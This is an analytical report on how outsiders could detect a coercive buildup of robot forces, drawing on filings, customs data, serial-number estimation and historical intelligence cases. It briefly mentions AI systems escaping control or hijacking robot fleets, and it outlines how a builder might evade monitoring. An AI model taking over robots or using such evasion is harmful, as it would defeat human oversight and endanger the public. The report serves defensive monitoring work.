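UBTech announced the Fangchenggang contract, worth 264 million yuan, in November 2025. The robots are to guide travellers, patrol and move goods near the border with Vietnam. The number of robots has to be estimated. 廖 reports that UBTech earned about 820 million yuan in 2025 from 1,079 full-size humanoids and related services, or about 760,000 yuan per robot. At that price, the contract would cover about 350 robots, or fewer if it also pays for software, training and maintenance.

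Foundation's chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, set out a plan in 2025 to build 50,000 Phantoms, but no public contract comes close to supporting that number. At $30,000 a robot, McKinsey's lowest estimate for a humanoid's parts, the $24 million Pentagon contract that the company described to Duncan would cover the parts for 800 robots, and much of the money is probably for research. If Foundation built 50,000 robots anyway, who received them would matter much more than the target does now.

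### Company filings and industry surveys

Filings are the most reliable source on listed companies, which must publish audited accounts. They also give separate figures for production, shipments and sales, which surveys mix together. Unitree built 5,716 humanoids in 2025 and shipped 5,511, but recorded only 5,215 as sold because some customers had not yet accepted delivery. Detecting a coercive buildup requires the production figure, because robots that a company kept would not be counted as shipped or sold.

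Company filings appear months after the sales they cover, and many don't include unit numbers. Outsiders then have to estimate unit sales by dividing revenue by price, which can be far off. Dividing Unitree's 2025 humanoid revenue by the 85,000 yuan list price of the basic G1 gives about 10,200 robots, nearly twice the true number, because many customers bought more expensive versions. Private companies such as Figure and Foundation don't have to publish accounts.

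Surveys cover private companies too, and research firms publish them within weeks. But the firms rely on what makers and suppliers are willing to tell them, and makers may overstate their numbers to rank higher. Omdia's figure for Unitree was off by 24 per cent, which is a fair guide to the accuracy of a good survey when the maker is open about its business, but a maker with something to hide could decline to answer.

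### Tender notices

Public bodies in many countries must advertise large purchases. A tender notice can reveal the buyer, the purpose, the value and sometimes the number of robots before delivery. In July 2025, for example, a subsidiary of the state-owned operator China Mobile awarded humanoid contracts worth up to 124 million yuan to AgiBot and Unitree. Reuters drew partly on such notices for its findings about the Chinese military.

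The value advertised in a tender notice is often a maximum that the buyer never spends, and an observer can easily count a tender and the later award as two purchases. Armies can also keep sensitive purchases off public websites, so tender notices are most useful for tracking what ordinary police and border forces buy, since they usually have less freedom to buy in secret.

### Customs data

Customs authorities count the robots that cross the border, regardless of what makers say in press releases. Until 2026, China had no separate customs code for humanoids or robot dogs. Shenzhen Daily's *New tariff categories added to boost high-tech trade* (2026) describes a new category for "intelligent bionic robots", in force since 1 January. China exported more than 10,000 robots in this category in the first half of 2026.

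It isn't clear whether the 10,000 exported robots were all humanoids. China Daily calls them biomimetic robots, which would include robot dogs. Hüseynzadə (2026), in *China exported more than 10,000 humanoid robots in the first half*, calls them humanoids and says they went to more than 90 countries and regions. China Daily's description is more likely to be right, because on Counterpoint's numbers 10,000 humanoids would be almost half the world's shipments. Small robot dogs could also be exported as toys.

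Without such a code, customs totals for robots are nearly useless here. Gasgoo's *China's Robot Exports Reach Nearly 20 Billion Yuan in First Five Months* (2026) reports that China exported 10.4 million robots between January and May, but cleaning robots made up over 70 per cent of their value.

China's customs administration publishes monthly exports by product code and destination. Exports averaged about 110 robots per country over six months, so 2,000 robots bound for one small country would be obvious within a couple of months. An exporter could avoid this with the methods used to hide drone parts, and most Chinese robots are never exported, so they don't appear in this data.

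### Satellite images

Satellites can photograph a factory without anyone's permission, and the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, has used satellite images to follow the growth of Russia's Alabuga drone factory. But the sharpest commercial images have pixels about 30 centimetres across, so a G1 humanoid, which is 45 centimetres wide at the shoulders, would fill one or two pixels and look much like a person from above. Military ground robots are larger and easier to spot when they are outdoors.

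Floor space is also a poor guide to how many robots a company makes. At the end of 2025 Unitree owned no buildings and rented about 37,000 square metres of mixed production, research and office space in Hangzhou business parks, so a satellite image would show ordinary office blocks. Tesla has one of the largest car factories in America but made far fewer humanoids than Unitree.

Power consumption, which analysts sometimes infer from heat or night-time light, would also have been misleading. Unitree used 3.7 million kilowatt-hours in 2025, about as much as 350 American homes. Its electricity use rose 2.6-fold that year while its revenue rose 4.3-fold.

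### Estimating output from part sales

Suppose suppliers sell 1,000,000 joint actuators in a year. If every one goes into a humanoid with 28 joints, makers can build 1,000,000 ÷ 28, or about 35,700 robots. But other industries buy joints too, so the estimate becomes:

robots = joints sold × (1 − share sold to other industries) ÷ joints per robot

The table uses joint counts of 23 for a basic G1, 28 for the body of Tesla's Optimus, and 43 for a G1 with movable wrists and hands.

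| Share sold to other industries | 23 joints per robot | 28 joints per robot | 43 joints per robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 43,500 | 35,700 | 23,300 |
| 25% | 32,600 | 26,800 | 17,400 |
| 50% | 21,700 | 17,900 | 11,600 |
| 75% | 10,900 | 8,900 | 5,800 |
| 90% | 4,300 | 3,600 | 2,300 |

The estimate gets less reliable as the share of joints sold to other industries rises. If an analyst puts that share at 90 per cent and it is really 95 per cent, the true number of robots is half the estimate. If the share were only 10 per cent, the same five-point error would matter little.

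Changes in sales can be more informative than the total. If other industries steadily buy 900,000 joints a year and total sales rise from 1,000,000 to 1,280,000, the extra 280,000 joints are enough for 10,000 humanoids with 28 joints each. But if demand from other industries normally varies by 10 per cent a year, or 90,000 joints, outsiders could not distinguish a buildup of fewer than about 3,200 robots from that normal variation.

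Some joints become spare parts or sit in warehouses, which makes the estimate too high. Builders that produce their own joints make it too low, by an amount outsiders can't calculate.

### Serial numbers and German tanks

If a maker numbers its robots 1, 2, 3 and so on, a few numbers are enough to estimate how many it has made. Call the highest number observed *m*, and the number of robots observed *k*. The estimate of the total is:

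N ≈ m + m/k − 1

The highest number seen is almost always below the true total, because the last robot made is unlikely to be in the sample. The numbers in a random sample are spread fairly evenly, with an average gap of about m/k. The true total should be above the highest number seen by about the same amount, so the formula adds that gap to the highest number.

If the highest serial number among 20 robots is 9,600, the average gap between numbers is 9,600 ÷ 20 = 480, and the estimated total is 9,600 + 480 − 1 = 10,079, or about 10,080. The total can't be below 9,600, and at the 95 per cent confidence level it is no higher than about 11,150. Twenty robots are enough to estimate the total to within about 10 per cent. Comparing estimates over time gives the production rate. If the estimate six months earlier was 4,080, the maker has been building about 1,000 robots a month.

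Allied economists used this kind of reasoning on German tanks in the Second World War. From 1943 a unit at the American embassy in London collected the markings on captured equipment. Gearbox numbers were especially useful because they ran in unbroken sequences. Richard Ruggles and Henry Brodie, who worked on the project, published the results in 1947 alongside German production records the Allies obtained after the war.

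| Month | Estimate from serial numbers | Estimate from conventional intelligence | German records |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 169 | 1,000 | 122 |
| June 1941 | 244 | 1,550 | 271 |
| August 1942 | 327 | 1,550 | 342 |

Conventional intelligence estimates, which drew on spies, prisoners and reports of factory activity, were between 4.5 and 8 times actual production. Estimates from serial numbers were 39 per cent too high for June 1940, when output was small, and within 10 per cent for the other two months. The economists also used wheel mould numbers from two captured tanks to estimate that Germany had built 270 Panthers in February 1944, compared with 276 in the records.

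The method would be harder to use on robots in peacetime. The Allies could examine captured tanks, and combat gave them a fairly random sample. An observer of robots would have to collect serial numbers from second-hand sales, repair records, photographs and machines on display, which over-represent robots that their owners are happy to show. If a maker reserved its latest 5,000 robots for a secret customer, none would be in the sample and the estimate would miss them.

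Makers can also easily defeat the method by giving robots random serial numbers or starting a separate sequence for each customer. German factories numbered in sequence because it helped with repairs and quality control, and robot makers have the same reasons to. But a maker that knew someone was counting could encrypt the serial numbers and still trace every robot itself.

The pattern of serial numbers may help show how many robots one buyer holds, which even a perfect estimate of the maker's total output would not. If 20 robots seen with one police force all had numbers between 4,000 and 4,900, the force probably received most of a single batch of about 900. If their numbers were scattered between 1 and 9,600, it more likely bought a few at a time.

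## Would a coercive buildup stand out from ordinary demand?

Even good figures for robot output and orders are a poor guide to which buyers intend coercion, because such buyers are rare and a dangerous force can be small. Knowing who commands the robots and what the buyer adds to them helps more, but outsiders usually learn these things late.

### Why most flagged orders would be innocent

Suppose that 1 in 100 large robot orders is coercive, and that some signal, such as an unusually large quantity, appears in 80 per cent of coercive orders and 10 per cent of the rest. Of 10,000 large orders, 100 are coercive, and the signal flags 80 of them. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 ordinary orders. Only 80 of the 1,070 flagged orders, or about 7 per cent, are coercive.

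A short formula gives the same result:

odds after the signal = odds before × (share of coercive orders flagged ÷ share of ordinary orders flagged)

The odds that an order is coercive start at 1 to 99. A flag multiplies them by 80 ÷ 10 = 8, giving 8 to 99. This multiplier, called the likelihood ratio, measures how well the signal separates coercive orders from ordinary ones. The table shows how the share of flagged orders that are coercive would change with the share of all orders that are coercive and the share of ordinary orders flagged, if the signal still caught 80 per cent of coercive orders.

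| Share of all orders that are coercive | Signal flags 10% of ordinary orders | Signal flags 1% | Signal flags 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7% | 45% | 89% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 7% | 44% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.08% | 0.8% | 7% |

Nobody knows which row is right. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, or three to four a year. With an average of roughly 150 countries, that is about a 2 per cent chance per country per year. Most plotters probably used troops and weapons that the state already had, so coups that began with a large purchase must have been much rarer. By contrast, many orders from police forces in repressive states may end in coercion, so even a weak signal could justify concern.

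A 7 per cent chance is still more than seven times the starting figure. It may justify telephoning the buyer, but it is too low to justify refusing the order. Inspecting every flagged buyer would be impractical, because 1,070 orders would take nearly 20 years at the US Bureau of Industry and Security's recent pace of 54 pre-shipment checks a year.

If a second signal of the same quality also appears, the flagged group shrinks to 64 coercive orders and 99 ordinary ones, and the coercive share rises to 39 per cent. A third signal raises it to 84 per cent. The share rises this much only if the signals are independent. A police force that wants tough radios tends to order spare parts and training too, for ordinary police work, so these three signals together may provide little more evidence than one.

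### A small force in a large market

If makers sold a million robots a year to civilian customers, a force of 20,000 would be 2 per cent of output. Omdia's first estimate of Unitree's 2025 shipments was off by far more than 2 per cent. Even a 10 per cent error in a market that size would be 100,000 robots, five times the force.

The humanoid market is still small enough that a coercive buildup would stand out. A force of 20,000 humanoids would be more than a third of likely shipments in 2026. Total output is therefore a better sign of a buildup now than it will be in a few years, when robots might also be more useful for coercion.

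But a coup may need far fewer than 20,000 robots, since Forethought notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough. A battalion usually has 500 to 1,000 soldiers, so 2,000 robots would be a comparable force if each were as useful as a soldier. That is less than 4 per cent of 2026 humanoid output and 0.2 per cent of a million.

Comparing an order with its buyer's or country's usual purchases would reveal a buildup better than comparing it with world output. Two thousand robots are a tiny share of a large market, but they would be a striking number for a small country or a company with 300 employees.

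### What German shipyards could have built

Governments have tried to infer intentions from production before, and the British naval scare of 1909 is one of the best-documented failures. Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* reconstructs what the Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, knew about German construction of dreadnoughts, the large battleships and battle cruisers that had made older ones obsolete.

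Guns and their mountings took longer to build than a dreadnought's hull, so the Admiralty watched Krupp, which made most of Germany's heavy guns. British officers toured its works in Essen and reported enormous new workshops. In July 1908 the director of naval intelligence concluded that Germany would soon be able to double its output and lay down eight or nine battleships a year, while the Admiralty put Britain's own maximum at six.

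Then evidence arrived that Germany was using this capacity. In October 1908 a Berlin newspaper reported that the navy had assigned two battleship orders about six months early, and the British naval attaché confirmed it. When a shipyard in Danzig refused to admit Trevor Dawson, a director of the arms company Vickers, he walked onto the ice in front of it and saw that work had begun on a battleship whose contract was not due until April. Dawson also reported that Krupp was buying 1,020 tons of nickel, an ingredient of armour plate, for the second half of 1909. The main British arms companies together used about that much in a year.

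The British government had expected Germany to have 13 dreadnoughts by spring 1912. The Admiralty then raised the forecast to 17 and thought 21 possible, while Britain would have 18. Germany actually had 10.

Most of the reports were accurate. Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the German naval programme, admitted in March 1909 that he had promised two contracts early. He said he did this to get a better price, and that one yard had started work early to avoid laying off workers. Neither ship entered service ahead of schedule. German yards took 36 to 40 months to complete a large warship, while the British Admiralty thought they could do it in two to three years. According to Seligmann, the Admiralty probably misjudged this because it saw excellent factories but missed two bottlenecks, the German navy's slow procurement system and late deliveries of armour plate from a monopoly supplier.

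An observer could easily make the same mistake with robots by adding up the capacity of a company's assembly lines without knowing that the company can't get enough roller screws or has too few customers. UBTech, for example, leaves most of its capacity idle.

The false alarm was expensive because Britain had already ordered four extra ships by March 1910. The government had justified them by the possibility that Germany would have 17 ships. That month Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the navy, counted 13 German ships completed or under construction and declined to repeat the forecast, according to Hansard (1910), the official record of Parliament. In Hansard (1911), a member of Parliament asks why Britain still planned to complete 20 dreadnoughts in 1912 and not 16. McKenna put off his answer to a later debate.

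### Ten bombers that looked like twenty

In the 1950s American officials feared a "bomber gap", a Soviet lead in bombers that could reach the United States. CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* traces the fear to an air display in 1955, where the same ten Bison bombers apparently flew past the reviewing stand several times in different formations. Observers thought they had seen at least 20, though the ten were probably all the Soviet Union had built. Since some aircraft are always under repair, analysts assumed that it might have up to 40.

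Forecasts of Soviet bomber production rose quickly. In the foreword to a 1956 intelligence estimate, the analysts admitted that their evidence was fragmentary and that they had also relied on judgements of what Soviet leaders would think they needed. They described a force that the Soviet Union could acquire and probably would, but said they were not confident that it would have that force by 1959. Garthoff reports in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that forecasts made from 1955 to 1957 reached 700 to 800 heavy bombers. The Soviet Union never had more than 150, plus 50 that it used as tankers.

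American U-2 spy planes began flying over the Soviet Union in the summer of 1956. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union had almost 100 Bison bombers, but the U-2 photographs showed none at nine long-range bomber bases, according to the CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap*. The 1957 estimate still predicted 400 to 600 heavy bombers and tankers for 1960. The next year's estimate cut that to between 100 and 200, according to *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, a comparison written by the president's son while he worked at the White House. Photographs of bases could correct the count of existing bombers at once, but the forecast also depended on beliefs about Soviet plans, which took longer to change.

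The next error was even larger. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, American analysts estimated that it would have up to 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, when it actually had four. Garthoff also lists underestimates, including one of Soviet ground forces in the early 1950s, but he attributes the exaggeration to poor information and a preference for worst-case assumptions. Analysts thought an underestimate could bring disaster, while an overestimate would only cost extra money. He adds that they almost never considered that the American response might affect what the Soviet Union built.

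That omission matters for robots too, because a government that reacts to a false alarm by building its own robot force gives its neighbours a real buildup to worry about.

### An order that did give warning

In 1978 British officials discovered that Pakistan was trying to buy inverters, devices that supply electricity at a steady frequency, from the British operations of Emerson Electric, an American company. Textile mills use inverters, but so do the centrifuges that enrich uranium for nuclear weapons, according to the Washington Institute. The director of a small trading company had tried to buy some for export to Pakistan.

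The British correctly concluded that Pakistan was probably building a secret enrichment plant. The Wilson Center's *U.S. and British Combined to Delay Pakistani Nuclear Weapons Program in 1978-1981* reproduces their reasoning. Pakistan was buying inverters in small lots through an intermediary, and the technical specifications matched a centrifuge plant. Few textile mills would have needed such inverters, so the purchases were much more likely if Pakistan was building an enrichment plant than if it was equipping textile mills. Pakistan also had a known reason to want a bomb, its fear of India, and France had just cancelled a contract to supply it with a plant for extracting plutonium.

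The warning still came late. When Britain first asked about inverters, an American official replied that the United States had no information about Pakistani work on centrifuges, according to the National Security Archive's *UK Inquiry on Exports of Inverters to Pakistan*. The buyer already had similar inverters from an earlier contract. Nonpro Archive's *Pages 125-129 from FCO 372113* (2023) shows that it also had trained engineers and enough design information for an ordinary electronics company to make more.

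Britain banned exports of inverters in November 1978. Over the next three years the United States sent about 300 diplomatic requests asking other governments to block sensitive sales. The US arms control agency credited the tighter controls with delaying Pakistan's nuclear program by two years, though it was judging its own government's policy. In December 1981 Israeli sources believed Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta was well advanced, while American and other sources thought it needed another decade of work (Christian Science Monitor, *On the trail of the A-Bomb makers*). Pakistan tested its first nuclear device in 1998 (Wisconsin Project, *Sidestepping Sanctions*).

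Analysts have also forecast output well when the product is large and slow to build. In February 2020, US naval intelligence expected China to have 400 warships by 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service (2020). The Congressional Research Service later quoted a Pentagon forecast of 395 for the same year. Both figures are forecasts, but they differ by only about 1 per cent. Analysts also knew that the buyer was the Chinese navy.

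| Case | What observers saw | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| German dreadnoughts, spring 1912 | New gun workshops, early contracts, nickel purchases | 17, perhaps 21 | 10 |
| Soviet heavy bombers, around 1960 | An air display, incomplete factory data | 700 to 800 | No more than 150, plus 50 tankers |
| Soviet intercontinental missiles, mid-1961 | A satellite launch and a missile test | Up to 500 | 4 |
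| Chinese warships, 2025 | Ships in known yards | 400 | 395 in a later forecast |
| Pakistani inverters, 1978 | Small orders with unusual specifications, through an intermediary | A secret enrichment plant | Correct |

The forecasts for German and Soviet weapons depended on what a rival could build and might want, while the British judgement about Pakistan depended on inverters, which had few other uses, and a buyer who was hiding. Robots are closer to the German and Soviet cases because ordinary customers want the same machines and parts. A robot order would be as informative as the inverter orders only if the buyer asked for something that warehouses, theme parks and universities don't need.

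### What a leader's own force has looked like

A buyer building up a coercive force might resemble the armed units that rulers have long kept to answer to them personally. For her book *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), the political scientist Erica De Bruin compared security forces in 110 countries. She found that coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who balance the regular army with presidential guards, militarised police or militias. But these forces also cause resentment in the army, which can provoke new coup attempts.

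Ghana's first president, Kwame Nkrumah, took his guard regiment out of the army's command and equipped it with Soviet help. Army and police officers overthrew him in February 1966, and the regiment's privileges were among their grievances. The officers could see who commanded the guard and how well it was equipped, so they didn't need production statistics to notice it.

A guard is weak evidence by itself, since many democracies have ceremonial or protective guards. It is more suspicious if a leader creates a new unit, moves an existing one outside the normal chain of command, or gives it equipment the army lacks.

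A robot guard would have fewer people who might talk or refuse orders. But the regular army would still lose money and status to it, and the army's officers would have the same reasons to object as Nkrumah's did.

### Ranking the signals

Intelligence agencies distinguish an indicator, a sign that would suggest a threat, from an indication, an observed case of that sign. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, apply this method to the danger of AI systems escaping human control. Three or more indicators in a single case are enough to reach the second-highest of their six warning levels. The same rule would suit robots if the indicators are reasonably independent.

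The table ranks eight indicators by how well they would distinguish coercive orders from commercial ones. The ranking and the warning times are judgements, since there is no known coercive robot buildup to test them against. Warning time is the period from when outsiders could first notice an indicator to the first use of the robots.

| Rank | Indicator | Innocent explanation | Probable warning time | How a builder could hide it |
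|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buyer and chain of command, especially a unit that answers to one person | Ordinary guard or police units | Months to years | Order through a civilian ministry or company |
| 2 | Weapon mounts and aiming software | Military research, bomb disposal | Days to months | Fit them last |
| 3 | Communications that resist jamming | Mines, fire services | Weeks to months | Change the radios after delivery |
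| 4 | Storage of many idle robots | Unsold stock, delayed projects | Months | Put the robots to work |
| 5 | Training in crowd control or assault | Police and rescue exercises | Weeks to months | Train in simulation |
| 6 | Spare parts far beyond normal wear | Fear of import bans | Months | Build up stocks slowly |
| 7 | Secrecy about the buyer or purpose | Commercial confidentiality | Months, if anyone notices | Buy openly with a believable purpose |
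| 8 | Sudden loss of civilian supply | Shortages, a popular new model | Weeks to months | Expand production first |

The buyer's identity ranks first because every other signal is ambiguous without it. An order for a hundred robot dogs with jam-resistant radios is more worrying from a new presidential guard than from a mining company. "Buyer" must include anyone who can command the robots after delivery, including the manufacturer if it can install new software on every robot it has sold.

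Weapon mounts have fewer innocent explanations than anything else in the table. They rank second because a builder can leave them until the last few days. A humanoid with good hands might not need a mount, since it could in principle hold an ordinary rifle. In that case, the buyer's purchases of rifles and ammunition would be more revealing than anything about the robots.

Storage ranks fairly high as a sign of a coercive buildup because idle robots earn nothing. Two thousand basic G1s cost 170 million yuan, or about $25 million, at list price. A company that keeps them in a warehouse for a year loses money, but a commander saving them for an emergency has no reason to use them sooner. The U-2 flights of 1956 are a precedent because their photographs of bases revealed more about the Soviet bomber force than estimates of factory output had. However, robots are much easier to keep indoors than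 bombers.

A buyer with large stocks of spare parts might expect losses in combat, or it might fear losing its supplier. American laboratories, for example, have good reason to stock parts for Chinese robots.

The bottom two signals misled Britain in 1909. When the Danzig shipyard refused to admit visitors, the attaché took this as proof that it was hiding a battleship. The battleship was real, but it wasn't part of a plan to finish ships faster. At about the same time, a German nickel producer stopped exporting, which looked like a shift from civilian to military supply. In the robot market, Unitree's unnamed largest customer is probably just a distributor.

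### The three cases

When a state arms against its neighbours, the buyer is usually its army. Armies buy robots for many reasons, so the buyer's identity is weak evidence of a coercive buildup. Foreign intelligence services would learn more from spare parts, storage near a border and exercises with large numbers of robots. They could also compare robot deliveries with other things a state planning a war would need, such as fuel and field hospitals. Warning is most likely for this kind of buildup, since governments already collect such information about their rivals.

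A government that arms against its own people gives the clearest signal at the top of the ranking and the weakest further down. It may not need weapon mounts, because robots can block a street or hold a suspect without guns. Police also have ordinary reasons to want jam-resistant radios and crowd-control training. But assigning the robots to a new unit that reports directly to the president would be hard to explain as routine. Officers, civil servants and journalists inside the country are best placed to notice this, while outsiders who watched only trade would see an ordinary police order.

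The private builder in Forethought's scenario would probably trigger the fewest signals. It makes its own robots, so it places no orders for finished ones. The robots work in its factories, so they aren't idle, and it needs no weapon mounts if it plans to build drones at the end. The only remaining signals are secrecy and loss of civilian supply, the two weakest indicators in the table, and a fast-growing company can explain both. Purchases of explosives or military-grade sensors would be much stronger evidence, but an observer watching only robots would miss them. Everyone could know that the builder controls a large fleet without learning anything about its intentions.

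### Can a software update turn workers into soldiers?

The usefulness of these indicators depends on how quickly civilian robots can become a military force. *Why does a large robotic workforce automatically mean a large robotic army?* (2026), an article from RethinkX, a think tank that forecasts technological change, argues that a robotic workforce is nearly the same thing as an army, because a robot that stocks a warehouse today can guard a perimeter or support combat tomorrow with new software and the right equipment. On this view, a country with millions of working robots would have a reserve that needs no recruitment or basic training and could change roles in an afternoon, so there would be no separate buildup to detect.

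RethinkX concedes, however, that combat use would still require weapons, hardening (protection against damage and interference) and secure command and control. Each of these takes work on physical machines, and someone might see that work.

RethinkX also cites American car factories that switched to tanks and aircraft in the Second World War, but that history also supports the opposite view, because the conversion was slow and conspicuous. Carmakers stopped producing civilian cars in February 1942, which buyers could see. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in 1941 and did not reach one bomber an hour until 1944. A robot fleet could convert faster than a car factory because the robots already exist.

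There is little evidence from actual conversions. The M-81, a robot dog with a rocket launcher that exhibitors displayed in Russia in 2022, was mostly for show. Vision of Humanity cites a finding by Stanford researchers that AI-powered robots still fail nine in ten everyday tasks. If that is right, a software update can't yet turn a warehouse robot into a reliable guard, though the figure may soon be out of date.

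The disagreement is mostly about which jobs the robots would do. Andreas Urbanski, a former Airbus and Google Cloud employee, expects most military robots to scout, clear mines and carry supplies, according to Vision of Humanity. A civilian robot could carry supplies or patrol a fence almost as soon as it received new software. Fighting an army is much harder because the robot must aim and fire without falling over, work under jamming, and distinguish friend from enemy, and its owner must test all this outdoors before relying on it.

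Standing in doorways, following people and filming crowds are much closer to the first kind of job, so the software-update view may be nearly right for a government that turns a civilian fleet against its own people. An attack on a neighbour will probably require at least months of visible preparation, unless the civilian robots only support soldiers and drones that the attacker already has.

### What a careful builder would do

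A builder could also use any published list of indicators to learn what to avoid. A careful builder would buy through several companies over several years. Twenty thousand robots over four years would be 5,000 a year, or half a per cent of a market of a million robots a year. It would put the robots to work in warehouses and hospitals, so they would not attract attention by sitting in storage, and their work would pay for part of the fleet. The builder would buy radios and weapons separately and install them at the end.

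Each of these choices has a drawback for the builder. Robots that work all day wear out, and robots kept in different buildings take time to collect. A force that has never trained together may fail when the builder first needs it, and a builder that fits weapons in the last week has no time to fix a faulty mount. Using several front companies requires more accounts, staff and contracts, any of which might expose the plan, as happened with the importers that supplied Russia's Orlan-10.

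A government building up a robot force may also want to look stronger than it is. The Soviet air display of 1955 made ten aircraft look like a large fleet, and a government could do the same with a parade of humanoids or a film of a robot assault. The presence or absence of such a display is weak evidence of whether a large force exists.

Robots also leave less time to react than older weapons did. The 1909 scare was about ships that Germany would finish three years later, and Pakistan tested a nuclear device 20 years after Britain noticed the inverters. AgiBot shipped roughly 1,500 humanoids a month in the first half of 2026. At that rate, one company could supply 2,000 robots in about six weeks and 20,000 in just over a year. Some makers have spare capacity, which would shorten both periods.

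The earliest signals are therefore the least specific. Parts orders and new factories might appear a year or more before a force is ready, but nearly all of them will have commercial explanations. Weapon mounts on hundreds of police robots are much harder to explain, but they may appear only days before the robots are deployed on the streets. Evidence of who will command the robots is probably the best compromise, because whoever is building the force has to settle the chain of command before using it and can't easily give an innocent explanation for it.

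Even this evidence can be very hard to see. An army needs officers, barracks and a budget, and people notice when a leader provides these to a new unit. Someone amassing robots that all run one company's software may need only the digital key that approves updates and a few people who can use it. Changing who holds that key would leave no trace in customs records or satellite images.

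## What monitoring could be set up, and who would have to agree?

Governments could require people to report who holds robots and who commands them, which customs records and satellite images don't reveal. The table compares six measures, from the least demanding, a rule that sellers question their bulk buyers, to the most demanding, a treaty that puts foreign inspectors in factories. The entries are judgements, because most of these measures haven't been tried on robots.

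| Measure | Who would collect the information | State arming against neighbours | Government arming against its own people | Private builder | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers' checks on bulk buyers | Makers and dealers | Little | Little | Nothing, if it makes its own robots | Any maker that wants the sale |
| Reports of large orders | A national agency | Some, if it buys abroad | Some, if it buys abroad | Much, if robots kept for its own use count | Robot companies, legislators |
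| Register of large fleets | A national agency | Little, since armies would be exempt | Little | Much | Owners, privacy groups, legislators |
| Published army and police purchases | Legislature and auditors | Some | Much, if the legislature is independent | Nothing | The government and its party |
| Shared export-licence data | Allied licensing ministries | Some | Some | A little, from imported parts | Any ally, for its own data |
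| Factory inspection by treaty | Foreign inspectors | Much | Some | Much, if the treaty covers its factories | Any country with a robot industry |

### Sellers' checks on bulk buyers

In October 2022 six robot makers, including Boston Dynamics and Unitree, promised in an open letter to review customers' intended uses "when possible". They also pledged not to arm their general-purpose robots or support others who do, but said they did not object to existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement. Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022) reproduces the letter. *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* (2022), from the signatory Open Robotics, describes about a year of work with the other companies.

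The pledge contains no way to check whether a company keeps it. Signatories don't have to publish which customers they refuse, and the letter contains nothing about the size of orders. It also binds only the companies that signed, which don't include Ghost Robotics, an American company that sells robot dogs to armies.

Armed robot dogs have since become a regular sight in Chinese military exercises. By June 2024, American lawmakers wanted the Pentagon to study the threat from Chinese robot dogs that carry rifles, according to *Chinese military's rifle-toting robot dogs raise concerns in Congress* (Shane, 2024). Two reports from August 2026 describe armed robots made by Unitree, which had signed the pledge. *China's newest robotic wolf climbs rocks, and carries heavy loads* (Udinmwen, 2026) links an armed version of the company's AS2-W wheel-legged robot to joint military drills in Mongolia.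 *How US military funding propelled China's robot dogs* (Martina, 2026) reports that Chinese state television showed an armed Unitree robot with PLA troops on an exercise.

Neither report proves that Unitree broke its promise, because the army could have bought the robots from a dealer and armed them itself. A company that recorded the final buyer of every large order could probably find out who supplied these machines, but Chinese makers have a strong reason not to ask. Two days after the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026, the PLA's newspaper called for researchers to move such technology faster from laboratories to military training grounds, according to Reuters' investigation as published by Asharq Al-Awsat.

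In a useful check, the seller would ask a bulk buyer who will hold the robots, where they will work and who will control their software. This would take the seller a few hours per order. The larger cost is the business it may lose to competitors that don't ask, so checks will probably stay weak unless a government requires them of every seller.

### Reports of large orders

A rule in American gun law would suit robot sales. A dealer who sells two or more handguns to the same buyer within five business days must report it to the federal authorities. The report doesn't stop the sale, but investigators learn from it that someone is buying in quantity. Robot sellers could file a similar report whenever a customer's purchases over twelve months passed a threshold.

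A lower threshold catches more buyers who split their orders, but produces more paperwork. If earlier quarterly trends hold, makers will ship about 54,000 humanoids and 70,000 four-legged robots in 2026, or 124,000 in all. Dividing that total by the threshold gives the largest possible number of buyers to report. The last column shows how many front companies a builder would need to collect 2,000 robots without any one company reaching the threshold.

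| Threshold (robots per buyer per year) | Most buyers to report, 2026 | Most buyers to report, at a million robots a year | Front companies needed for 2,000 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2,480 | 20,000 | 41 |
| 100 | 1,240 | 10,000 | 21 |
| 500 | 248 | 2,000 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 124 | 1,000 | 3 |

The real number of reports would be far below 1,240 a year, since many robots go to laboratories and small firms, but even 1,240 would need only about three full-time staff at four hours each. A threshold of 100 therefore looks manageable, and it would make a builder run 21 companies, each with accounts and staff who might talk. The rule would have to add up purchases by companies under common ownership, because otherwise the 21 could be subsidiaries of one firm.

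To be worth having, the rule would have to cover robots that a maker keeps for itself, since a private builder like the one in Forethought's scenario never places an order. The government would then know each year how many robots the company had added to its own factories, and therefore how large a force the company could assemble, though not what it intended.

Monitoring also depends on who receives the reports. If a government plans to use robots against its own people, domestic reports would go to that same government and be useless, so the warning would have to come from the country that supplied the robots. Supplier countries could publish totals for each destination and type of customer, such as police forces, without naming companies. Manufacturers would object that even these totals help their competitors, and a supplier government might prefer not to embarrass a good customer.

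### A register of large fleets

An order report shows who bought robots, but not who has them two years later. A register would track them through resale and scrapping. The United States began requiring owners to register drones that weigh more than 250 grams in 2015. A court struck the rule down for hobbyists in 2017, and Congress restored it later that year.

Weight is a poor threshold for ground robots, since a lawn mower can weigh more than a robot dog. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the American research organisation RAND, may offer a better one. Its main concern is robots that combine high mobility, dexterous hands and enough onboard computing to run artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. An enemy, or an AI system acting on its own, could hijack millions of such robots with one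 software update.

The RAND paper proposes three layers of protection, which are safe design, security against tampering and hacking, and legal rules. Its examples of legal rules include:

- a ban on AGI in the software that controls mobile robots
- software updates only at authorised charging stations, over a cable
- a ban on wireless signals except from authorised controllers
- a beacon that announces each robot's location and status to people, other robots and authorised systems nearby

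Vermeer and colleagues also want regulators to ask for a reason whenever a maker adds a capability that the job doesn't need.

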